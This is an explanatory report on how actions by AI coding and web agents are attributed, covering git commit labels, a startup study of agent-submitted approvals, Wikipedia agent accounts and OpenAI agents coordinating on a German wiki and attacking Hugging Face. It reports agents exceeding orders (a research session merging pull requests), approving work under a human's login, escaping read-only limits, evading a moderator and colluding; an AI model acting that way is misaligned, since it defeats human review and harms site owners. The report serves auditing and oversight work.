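A *coding agent* is an AI agent that edits a program's files and runs commands, typically on a programmer's own computer. Its commits therefore carry the name and email address from the programmer's git settings. It usually pushes them with the programmer's GitHub login, which is stored on the same computer, and GitHub doesn't require it to have its own account.

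Suppose Ana looks after the software of an online shop and asks an agent to hold back large orders until a manager approves them. The commit looks like this:

```
author     Ana <ana@shop.example>  Tue 10:41
committer  Ana <ana@shop.example>  Tue 10:41

Send orders over £500 for approval
```

The record would look the same if Ana had written the code herself. This is the default behavior, and she hasn't disguised anything. It is also becoming more common. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits and pushes as developers build with agents.

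Some companies choose this arrangement. Dust's *GitHub Tool now supports personal credentials* (2025) announced that issues and comments its agent posted on GitHub would now appear under the user's name instead of the bot's. Dust, which sells agents to businesses, said this made audit trails clearer. The user's name does show which employee set the task, which a bot account shared by a whole company doesn't, but a reader who sees only that name can't tell that an agent was involved.

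### "Co-authored-by" and the VS Code dispute

The simplest remedy is a line in the commit message that names the agent. Many tools use the "Co-authored-by" trailer, which GitHub introduced for people who program in pairs. GitHub shows the co-author's picture next to the commit.

Until February 2026, commits made with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, didn't show that it had been used. Codex now adds "Co-authored-by: Codex" by default. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* explains that the program instructs the model to include this line in the commit message, rather than inserting it directly, and the model usually does. The line is missing if Codex writes the code but a developer types the commit command by hand. Developers can also replace the line with any text or switch it off, and as of March 2026, employers couldn't prevent this through Codex's central policy file. The default line names only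 the product, so it doesn't help anyone find the session that produced the commit.

A label can also appear where it doesn't belong. In March 2026 VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, gained a setting, off by default, that names Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, as a co-author of commits. In April a product manager proposed turning it on for every commit that involved AI in any way, including automatic line completion, and a colleague, Dmitriy Vasyura, approved the change. Developers then found the co-author line on commits they had made with the AI features disabled, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. VS Code added the line after users had finished editing the message, so they couldn't delete it before committing. One developer discarded Copilot's suggested message and wrote a new one, but Copilot was still listed as co-author.

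It's FOSS reported that Microsoft had made the change without a release note. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author* found it in the release notes, though one complained that Microsoft had buried it. A user quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* worried about seeming to use an AI tool their employer hadn't approved. Vasyura apologised, saying that some customers expected the feature and that he hadn't examined the change closely enough. Microsoft switched the setting off again and fixed the faulty detection.

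Much of the anger was about credit, but the false labels also made the commit record less accurate. A trailer is part of the commit, so removing one from a published history changes the hashes. Anyone who counts Copilot's contributions by trailer will therefore include some commits from those weeks that Copilot did not contribute to.

### Can an agent be an author?

Calling an agent a co-author raises another problem, because authors have duties. In November 2025 a contributor sent the git project a patch that listed Aone-Agent, an Alibaba agent, as co-author. Junio C Hamano, git's maintainer, asked how this fitted with the contributor's obligations under the Developer Certificate of Origin, the promise behind a "Signed-off-by" line. He also asked how the contributor knew that the agent hadn't copied code the project had no right to use.

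*"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, is less strict. It notes that only people can be authors under US copyright law, but accepts "Co-authored-by" as a record of where code came from, without any legal claim. It also mentions a proposed "ai-assisted-by" trailer, which would avoid the confusion over authorship.

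The Linux kernel's developers had already separated the two functions. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, in the version released with Linux 7.0, forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by" because only a human can legally certify where the code came from. The person who submits a patch must review the code, sign off on it and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the agent and its model version. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 maintainers' meeting, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus.

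In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, complained that the "Assisted-by" line had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies. He saw no use for the information and said that most people outside the core group didn't disclose their use of AI anyway. His patch shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. Jeff Layton, another developer, wanted to drop the requirement until the project knew why it was collecting the data. Someone else on the mailing list pointed out that the requirement couldn't be enforced, because reviewers can't disprove a contributor's claim not to have used AI.

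The longer form had at least one use. If a model kept making the same mistake, maintainers could have searched the history for its name and checked its other commits, which the shorter form made impossible.

By October, Levin himself was proposing to remove the line. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 had it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule and others deliberately ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had supported the line, now agreed it should go. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are worth having even if some people don't meet them. Torvalds thought that what mattered was whether developers understood their code, whatever tools they had used.

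Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a report on the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed that this information could go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR, a personal blog, objects that when somebody later finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote the code. The email should survive in the mailing list's archive, but a reader of the git history would have to look for it there. The Linux kernel's current guide no longer has a section on "Assisted-by", but it still makes the human submitter responsible for everything.

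This seems a reasonable choice for a project that mainly needs someone to take responsibility for each patch. So many contributors left the line out that reviewers could learn almost nothing from its absence. But readers now can't tell from the kernel's history which changes came from agents. The 10% figure doesn't show how often contributors labelled such changes, because nobody knows how many changes came from agents.

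### One startup's labels

Researchers have compiled large collections of agents' work from public repositories. Chung and Hassan, for example, classified 29,585 *pull requests* from agents by who started them and who approved them. A pull request is a proposal on GitHub to merge commits into a project, which other people can review first. Such collections are a poor measure of how often people label agents' work, because researchers are most likely to find work that somebody labelled.

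Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, had better evidence about a much smaller group. He is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, and works with two other engineers. The study covers all 786 pull requests that the firm merged into its product's repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of these, 63 came from an ordinary bot that updates outside code. The rest divide as follows:

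| Opened from | With an agent label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's account | 59 | 428 |
| The two engineers' accounts | 170 | 66 |

Manji counts 657 of the 786 pull requests as linked to agents. Of these, 229 have a label. The other 428 are unlabelled but came from his own account, and he includes them because agents opened nearly all of his pull requests. To test this assumption, he searched the saved transcripts of his agents' sessions for the commands that had opened the more recent ones, and found them for 330 of 342.

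Only about a third of the agent-linked pull requests had a label. The engineers labelled most of theirs, while about one in eight of those from Manji's account, which opened the most, had a label. Manji found that labels depended on how people had set up their work rather than on who wrote the code. The engineers' 66 unlabelled pull requests may also include agents' work, since both engineers used agents.

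### Approvals that an agent submitted

Bashi AI's customers give it confidential financial documents, and it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects customers' data. An auditor may ask who approved a change and whether the firm tested it first. The firm therefore adopted a common rule that an account other than the author's had to approve each change, and automatic tests had to pass, before the change could enter the main version of the code. The team began following the rule on 28 September, and GitHub enforced it without interruption from 3 October.

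Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once through his own GitHub account. One session reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, while another merged finished work. From 28 September his account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, and an agent session submitted every approval. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji, the technical lead.

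GitHub's records alone couldn't have shown this. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, and Manji searched about 2,240 of these files for commands that approved or merged a pull request. He matched each command to the event that followed it in GitHub's records, allowing up to ten minutes for a direct command and four hours for a script that waited for tests to finish. He checked 30 of the matches by hand and found one mistake. He had linked a merge to a command that somebody had stopped, but a later command from an agent had made the merge.

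He also checked whether the firm had followed its rule. This is harder than counting approvals, because a pull request can change after someone approves it. Suppose Ana opens one whose latest commit is `4e1c`, and Ben approves it at 10:00. At 10:05 she adds another commit, `88da`, and at 10:06 she merges everything. The pull request has an approval, but Ben never saw the final version. For each merge, Manji's script therefore did the following:

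1. It found the pull request's last commit.
2. It looked for an approval of exactly that commit, from an account other than the author's, that came before the merge and that nobody had withdrawn or replaced.
3. It took the latest test run on that commit to have started before the merge, and checked that the run had also finished successfully by then.

GitHub can enforce the same conditions, but the script uses the records to check whether each merge met them, so it can also find merges that escaped enforcement. Up to 27 September, only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions, mostly because nobody had approved the others. Over the next five days, 41 of 59 met both. Agents had got past the firm's restrictions several times. The firm's records were also sometimes wrong. On 1 October, a script recorded four merges as having passed the tests, but three had failed and the fourth had no test run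 that began before the merge.

From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main version, not counting the ordinary bot, met both conditions. But 71 of them (27%) had no valid approval except one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. For 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent label. In those cases, an agent had worked on the code and another agent had submitted the approval, but on GitHub it looked as if one engineer had checked another's work.

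Six merges outside the main version failed the check. On 14 October agents had prepared a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the one below. An engineer approved all eight. An agent then merged the top seven in 58 seconds, each into the pull request below it, which added a commit to that pull request. The engineer's approval for each of the next six therefore applied to an older version, and tests on the new version didn't start until about 8 to 11 minutes after the merge. This didn't break the firm's rule, which covered only the main version and releases. An engineer approved the combined change before it went into the main version, and the tests passed. GitHub's history attributes the agent's seven merges to the technical lead.

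### Why nobody can say who decided

Manji sometimes decided to accept a change himself and had a session pass on his approval. At other times he left the decision to a session that he had told to look hard for faults. He didn't record which he had done for each change. GitHub shows which account approved a change, and the transcripts show which session issued the command and the review it had written. Neither shows whether Manji had read the code or made the decision.

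His instructions aren't a reliable guide either. On 19 August he started a research session with explicit orders to report back and take no action. The session merged two pull requests, and he found out from a routine query rather than from its report.

Engineers approved the other 192 merges, but they may have had help from agents. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. This engineer had also approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged before anyone fixed the figure.

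The study covers one small firm, and the period of continuous enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji studied his own account, chose which incidents to record and managed both engineers he surveyed. He used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so his go back only to 14 September, and he had none from the engineers' computers. No auditor has assessed the evidence.

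These are good reasons not to assume that 27% is typical, but they matter less for the finding about decisions. Manji had the transcripts, the administrator's view of the repository and his own memory, and he still couldn't establish who had decided on the approvals in his name. An outside auditor would have had less evidence. When the study ended, 43 of the 71 merges had already reached the version of the software that the firm's customers used.

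### Separate accounts and a record of who pushed

Manji's first recommendation is to give agents their own accounts and keep approvals for people. A separate account isn't enough on GitHub, because an account that can open pull requests can also review them. The firm would also have to list the people whose approvals count. An agent could then comment on a change, but its approval wouldn't count towards the requirement. If a firm wants a separate record of who decided, the agent must not be able to write to it.

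That would make it much clearer who had clicked "approve", as long as no agent could use a listed person's login. It wouldn't show how much the person had read. Agents also work so fast that it is difficult to require a person's approval for everything. Manji cites Anthropic's statement that it merges over 30,000 changes a day. Since September 2026 GitHub has let its own Copilot reviewer give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. This removes the human check for those changes, but the approval appears under the reviewer's own name. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI hadn't made the switch, and its agents were still using Manji's account.

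A separate account for an agent also needs a link to whoever set the task, which a delegation token could provide.

GitHub has started to record which logged-in account pushed each commit, information that git leaves out. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026), published on 12 October, announced that the company would store this permanently and show it alongside the author and committer. At first, only some business customers can use this. They can also turn on a rule that rejects a commit if the committer's email address doesn't belong to the account pushing it.

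This deals well with Tom's false commit to Maria's project plan. His own account would appear as the pusher, and the optional rule would block the commit, though he could still name himself as committer and Maria as author. The new record doesn't help with an agent on Ana's computer, because the agent pushes with Ana's login and GitHub correctly records her account. The PHP project's developers took more than a week to work out which accounts their attacker had used. The record would have shown them the accounts, but not who the attacker was.

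### Session numbers in cloud logs

Coding agents also act outside git. They can start servers and delete stored files on cloud services, again with an engineer's login. Steele, an engineer who writes about Amazon Web Services (AWS), built a demonstration that adds the agent's session to Amazon's own log. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, describes how it works on a Mac:

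1. When a coding agent runs another program, it passes along some settings, which often include a number for the current session.
2. The engineer's laptop needs temporary credentials from AWS. A small program on the laptop looks for those settings before it requests them.
3. The program sends what it found to the firm's sign-in service. An Apple security feature lets the service confirm that the request came from an unaltered copy of the program.
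4. The sign-in service puts the details in a signed token, and AWS copies them into its log.

Shortened and put into plain words, the entry from Steele's test reads:

```
on behalf of    aidan
agent           amp
agent session   T-01a23088...
laptop          J67WRH06T2
time            1 December 2026, 11:22:45
```

If an agent deletes a folder of customer files, the firm can use the log to find the conversation in which it happened. The firm could also let engineers open certain files but block their agents from doing so. Of the fixes so far, this is the closest to the ID for each session that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, although a firm sets it up for its own staff and outsiders don't see it.

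Apple's feature shows that nobody has altered the small program, but the program still relies on settings that come from the agent's side. Steele says that a malicious agent could avoid detection and that the aim is to help firms run their systems, not to lock them down. A missing session number therefore doesn't prove that a person acted. Steele also says that AI wrote all the demonstration's code and that he hasn't reviewed it closely. A session number is useful only while the transcript exists, so a firm whose agents delete transcripts after 30 days would have to save copies elsewhere.

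### From a line of code to the conversation behind it

A month after Ana's change, a colleague wonders why the limit is £500. `git blame` shows Ana's name and a commit message that doesn't explain the figure. The reason may be in her conversation with the agent, and two recent tools are designed to keep the code linked to that conversation.

The first, Git AI, relies on the agent to report which lines it wrote each time it changes a file. When somebody commits the code, the tool stores a note linking each of those lines to the agent, the model and the session. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* stresses that the tool never guesses whether AI wrote something. This avoids wrongly attributing human work to AI, but the tool has no note for code from an agent that doesn't report its work. The company behind Git AI is now part of OpenAI, whose coding agent is one of those the tool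 tracks.

The notes also have to survive when a team squashes or rebases its commits. Git AI says they do, but in its June 2026 update notes the company acknowledged that several teams had found notes missing or attached to the wrong code after such operations. It says it has fixed these cases.

The second tool, Agent Blame, came out on 3 December 2026. Dethlefsen (2026) explains in *Introducing Agent Blame* that it records each edit by an agent, down to single characters, together with the step in the conversation that produced it. When someone squashes or rebases the commits, the tool looks for the same text in the new commit and traces it back to the original edit. WikiWho similarly traces words through a Wikipedia article's history. Dethlefsen says that keeping the link intact took longer than expected, and has not yet published the technical details or any measure of accuracy.

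If the link still works, Ana's colleague can click on the line and read what Ana asked for. The messages might show that she asked for a limit of £5,000 and the agent dropped a zero, or that she said "large orders" and the agent picked the number. Neither GitHub's record of who pushed the change nor a session number alone could distinguish these cases. The colleague can also ask an agent to explain the change, but the original messages are better evidence because the agent's answer would be a new interpretation of them.

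Even these messages may not show who made the decision, since Ana may have approved the change without noticing the figure. Agent Blame also covers only new edits that agents make through its own system. It stores the conversations in that system, so someone with only a copy of the git repository can't read them. A firm may have good reason to keep the conversations out of the repository, since people paste passwords and customers' details into them.

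## Wikis find AI agents among their editors, March to October 2026

Ana's colleague can ask her about the £500 limit, but wiki volunteers often have nobody to ask because they know only a stranger's account name. In 2026, some of these accounts turned out to belong to AI agents.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a blog post about the case, describes the account's article on the betting project Long Bets as competent and formatted just well enough to pass a casual review. But volunteers check every new article, and on 6 March they recognised the writing as AI-generated.

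The account hadn't edited faster than a person would, so only the style had revealed that it was an AI. It soon replied that it was an agent built with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without someone directing each step. It then added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the page should have identified a human operator.

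One editor responded by posting a string of characters that makes Claude stop answering. The account went silent, which was some evidence that it ran on Claude, although a person playing a prank could also have stopped typing. Another editor then blocked the account. Nobody had approved it as a bot, and it had also broken a guideline, in place since November 2025, against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

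Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what it had been for. (Blocked accounts can usually still write there.) The agent answered a day later and gave what it said was its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for, according to The Wikipedian. Wikipedia strictly forbids editors to reveal one another's real names, but it was unclear whether any human had broken the rule, or whether the name was right, since language models can invent names. Better confirmation came when a man named Bryan Jacobs spoke to the news site 404 Media as the agent's operator, as Gizmodo reported. As in the Seigenthaler case, the identification depended on someone admitting responsibility.

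When an editor tried the string of characters again, it no longer worked. The agent accused the editor of harassment and complained that asking about its operator was an attack on a private individual. Wikipedia then stopped the account from writing on its talk page too. The editor searched GitHub and found commits indicating that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. So a person was probably looking after the agent during the dispute, though a coding agent could have made those commits under the operator's name.

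The agent complained on its own blog and on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent on its choice of articles: "I chose them." Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. Gizmodo concluded that the bot was performing at its owner's behest, which goes further than the evidence, because Jacobs's remark was vague and covered only the protest posts, not the edits. The agent's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because a language model can write "I chose them" whether the topics came from its operator's instructions, an earlier session or its own search. The instructions and transcripts might show which, but Wikipedia's history contains neither.

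Some editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be an agent. Another replied that it made no difference to how they should proceed. This was right for the block, because an administrator only has to know which account to block. Who was responsible for the edits matters more to someone trying to prevent similar cases. If Jacobs picked the articles, talking to him might be enough, but if the agent picked them unprompted, other people's OpenClaw agents might do the same.

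On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through other people's home internet addresses, so CheckUser, the tool for comparing accounts' addresses, would have helped little. The account stopped editing and an administrator blocked it. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it never explained what it was, and it is still only suspected of being an agent.

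### The rule of 20 March

The day after that report, the English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule on AI-written text. The November guideline had covered only new articles, while the new one prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite the content of any article, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, provided they review the corrections and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language if they know that language well enough to check the result.

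Maiberg reported in 404 Media that the vote was 40 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, which is consistent with a total of 42 votes.

The rule applies to the text, so reviewers don't have to work out whether an agent saved it or a person pasted it from a chatbot. They still have to show that AI wrote it. Some people naturally write like a language model, and as Quartz notes, the guideline warns reviewers not to act on style alone. The volunteers had only style as evidence against TomWikiAssist until it replied to them. If it had denied being an agent, they would have needed other evidence, such as invented references in its text.

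In September 2026 the English edition also began warning people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot. The warning may catch a careless person, but it would miss an agent that submits text directly instead of pasting it.

### Thousands of names on a German wiki

The English Wikipedia has volunteers who check new articles every day, but DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for software developers, was almost abandoned. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. AI agents made nearly 17,000 edits to it between late May and early July 2026.

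Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, made this public on 4 September in a report called *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, they had wondered whether agents had left traces elsewhere on the web. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and old wikis were among its suggestions. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out the sequence of events they pieced together:

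- **24 May:** agents begin posting collections of links on DSEWiki.
- **2 June:** a human moderator notices what looks like spam and clears it away.
- **16 June:** activity explodes, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **19 June:** agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and one posts a warning to the others.
- **22 June:** the edits stop.
- **1 and 2 July:** there is a last burst, on a different topic.

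The agents appeared to be taking a timed test that required them to research questions on the web, and they left answers for one another. OpenAI had meant them to read the web without posting to it, but they got past that restriction.

News reports put the number of posts at 15,000, 17,000 or 18,000. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers found about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined, and that roughly 17,000 of them were edits to DSEWiki. Reuters's figure of "more than 15,000" edits is consistent with that. ICT Business places all 18,000 on the German wiki, apparently by mistake.

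Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents there were. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents posted to DSEWiki under 3,700 different names they had given themselves. Each name averaged fewer than five edits. One session could have used several names, and several sessions could have shared one, so 3,700 is a count of names, much as the 381 in the Orangemoody case was a count of accounts.

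### How good was the case against OpenAI?

The researchers named OpenAI in the title of their paper before the company had confirmed anything. They drew on several kinds of evidence, none of which was enough by itself.

Some of the names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", and eSecurity Planet lists these among the evidence. Anyone can type such a name. A hoaxer could have chosen them to embarrass the company, but would have had to write thousands of posts on a wiki that almost nobody read and hope that someone found them. More simply, another company's agents may have seen the names on the wiki and imitated them.

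The addresses narrow the possibilities further. All but about 250 of the edits to DSEWiki, or 98.5%, came from Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computers. Hundreds of hobbyists running agents at home would have left a much more varied set of addresses. OpenAI rents a great deal from Azure, but so do many other companies, and an outsider can't tell one customer's machines from another's. WikiScanner's matches had the same limitation. The addresses also wouldn't distinguish OpenAI from one of its own customers, who could run an agent on rented Azure machines and send calls to OpenAI only when the agent needed the model.

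Judging by the posts, an ordinary customer is unlikely to have run the agents. They were looking up things like construction wages in the United States and how common cancer is in Iowa, and they were short of time. Few people would set thousands of agents to answer the same obscure questions under time pressure, but a company that trains or tests language models would, because it can compare the agents' answers with a known result. That company could be OpenAI, one of its competitors, or a firm that runs tests for them.

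The agents noticed the moderator's deletions and warned each other about them, which a simple spam program would be unlikely to do. The edit times are more reliable than those in a git commit, because the wiki's server recorded them and the agents couldn't set them. Thousands of agents stopped within a day, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one organisation probably controlled most of them. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down on 22 June, but the test may have finished. The burst of activity in July shows that the stop wasn't permanent.

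The researchers found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, and visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. The ChatGPT-User traffic is weak evidence, because any ChatGPT user can cause the service to fetch a page. The visits from OpenAI-associated addresses are much better evidence, because few outsiders can use a company's own addresses. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports the researchers' claim that OpenAI employees "repeatedly" visited the site after the posts began. If so, people at OpenAI knew about the wiki. They might have gone there because the agents were OpenAI's, or because someone had told them that posts under OpenAI's name were accumulating on a German website, so the visits don't establish who wrote the posts.

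Together, the clues made OpenAI by far the most likely operator, though this was still an inference. The alternative was that another developer had run a huge test on Azure, with agents that sometimes used OpenAI's name, while OpenAI's own staff kept checking on them.

### OpenAI's acknowledgement

On the day the report came out, OpenAI told reporters it couldn't meaningfully respond to a report it hadn't reviewed, and disputed that the agents had hacked anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reported that a spokesperson also wouldn't say whether the agents belonged to OpenAI. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet. Within days, the company confirmed the agents were its own.

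OpenAI's admission is the strongest evidence in the case, since a company has little reason to admit falsely to something so embarrassing. It also reveals more than such an admission usually would, because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator. With TomWikiAssist these were different parties, so even if Anthropic had confirmed that the agent used Claude, editors would still have needed to learn that Jacobs was the operator.

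But an acknowledgement that the agents were OpenAI's doesn't identify the session behind any particular post. Only OpenAI could match the posts to its logs to determine which model wrote each one, under what instructions, and how many sessions were behind the 3,700 names. The logs might also show whether the company stopped the agents on 22 June. Reuters' sources said that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which seems odd if the company had shut it down more than ten weeks earlier. Perhaps the engineers who ended the test didn't tell them, or perhaps nobody intervened.

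Willison also asks how so many agents ended up on the same forgotten wiki, which outsiders can't determine. He suggests that training may have taught them to go there. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it good scores. If early agents found answers on DSEWiki and scored well, later ones might have been likely to look there from the start of their tasks. This could have happened without anyone choosing the wiki, and no single session's transcript would explain it. Willison asked OpenAI whether this had happened.

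### Matching traces on other sites

The researchers published the posts they had collected so that anyone could check or continue their work. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing more sites. He had given the data to his own agent and told it to search the web for the same traces, such as the odd names, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

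Others also investigated, and Reuters reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many had searched for strings of data from the German wiki and found identical ones posted elsewhere around the same time. They also looked for matching usernames and the same obscure questions. Some could trace posts to Azure addresses. Reuters reported at least ten additional sites, and Fortune (2026) reported twelve on 9 September.

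Byrd told Fortune that the new sites pointed to activity before and after the period the original report covered. The researchers thought these agents were a different group from the one that had attacked Hugging Face, because these had permission to access the web for their task.

If a long, meaningless string appears on both DSEWiki and another site in the same week of June, it is unlikely to be a coincidence and is good evidence that the sites are connected. A prankster couldn't have copied the string from the researchers' data, which wasn't published until September. But DSEWiki was public all along, so anyone's agent could have read the string there and reposted it. The connection to OpenAI still depends on the evidence from the German wiki. A shared username or question is weaker evidence that two sites are connected, particularly if many companies give their agents similar tests.

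OpenAI's acknowledgement concerned the German wiki. Unless the company also confirmed the activity on the other sites, their owners had only about the same evidence the researchers had started with.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

The Wikimedia Foundation can see much more on its own servers than a visitor can. After reading the reports about OpenAI's agents, its staff looked for similar activity. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, published the results on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length from her statement, which describes three kinds of activity.

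First, agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without seeking the approval that bots need. Almost all of the edits were tests in sandboxes, or practice areas, and general readers wouldn't have come across them. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation considered these potentially malicious. The agents saved their edits and the Foundation has released a list of them, so the description of them as "not published" by Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, is misleading.

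Second, agents had tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts for its volunteers and others. Some also used it to take notes about their tasks. Unlike the agents on DSEWiki, they didn't seem to have coordinated with each other there.

Third, agents had made millions of automated requests, downloaded millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. It found no evidence that anyone had broken into its systems or data.

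### Why the Foundation wrote "believes"

The Foundation said it believes that OpenAI operated these agents, but for the agents that took notes it said only that this was likely. Bot Mutiny's long account of the statement gives no reasons for either judgement. Outsiders can use the released list to examine the edits, but the list doesn't show why the Foundation attributed them to OpenAI.

The caution still makes sense. A website's own logs can show where a request came from, how the software identified itself and what it asked for, but these are the same kinds of clue the researchers had on DSEWiki, with the same weaknesses. To confirm its belief, the Foundation would need OpenAI to find the matching sessions. OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment from Greig's publication, The Record, so the Foundation had no confirmation like the one for the German wiki.

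*Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) omits this caution and lists the activity as things that the Foundation "discovered that OpenAI agents" had done. The search had also concentrated on OpenAI from the start. That was reasonable after the news from Germany, but the results can't show whether other companies' agents behaved better. An investigator who expects to find OpenAI may also be quicker to attribute ambiguous traffic to it.

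Deckelmann wrote that the Foundation was concerned about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". The 90-day limit on keeping IP addresses may have been part of the difficulty. By 4 September, when the report on DSEWiki appeared, the Foundation would normally have deleted the addresses behind any edit from before 6 June. If agents tested the Foundation's sandboxes in May, when they were trying out other wikis, investigators would not have had the IP addresses for those edits unless someone had saved them.

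Von Arx and colleagues could work out that nearly all of DSEWiki's edits came from Azure. Volunteers on the English Wikipedia would have found it even harder to do the same, because temporary accounts now hide the IP addresses of agents that edit without logging in, just as they hide people's.

The Foundation asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. Signed web requests would partly do this. If OpenAI had signed every request its agents sent, the Foundation could have separated those millions of requests from everyone else's without inferring anything from addresses. But a signature in the company's name wouldn't have shown which agent tried to change the citation tool, or what task it was working on.

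## Reading the provider's logs after the Hugging Face attack, July to October 2026

The Wikimedia Foundation could not confirm what it believed about its visitors, because the sessions that produced the visits were recorded in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI had been searching those logs since its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. It also let three outside researchers read roughly 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

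### Two partial views of one attack

Hugging Face detected intruders on its servers and locked them out on 13 July, but its own records couldn't show what instructions they had been following.

OpenAI had noticed a different problem, an outage in one of its internal systems on 4 July caused by heavy activity from its agents. The company opened a security investigation the next day, paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face began their work that evening.

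To attribute the attack, somebody had to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with the sessions in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI already had the transcripts, as in the DSEWiki case.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported what the transcripts contained. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but went back twice in August and spent six days there in all. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which Wijk and colleagues valued at about $400,000.

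The researchers first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can show what attackers did, but not how many other agents took no part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that were meant to work in isolation but had got past that restriction and used a shared message board. The researchers also received the board's contents, about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

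OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack. For each agent, the researchers worked out when it first read the board, first wrote a message and started attacking Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it.

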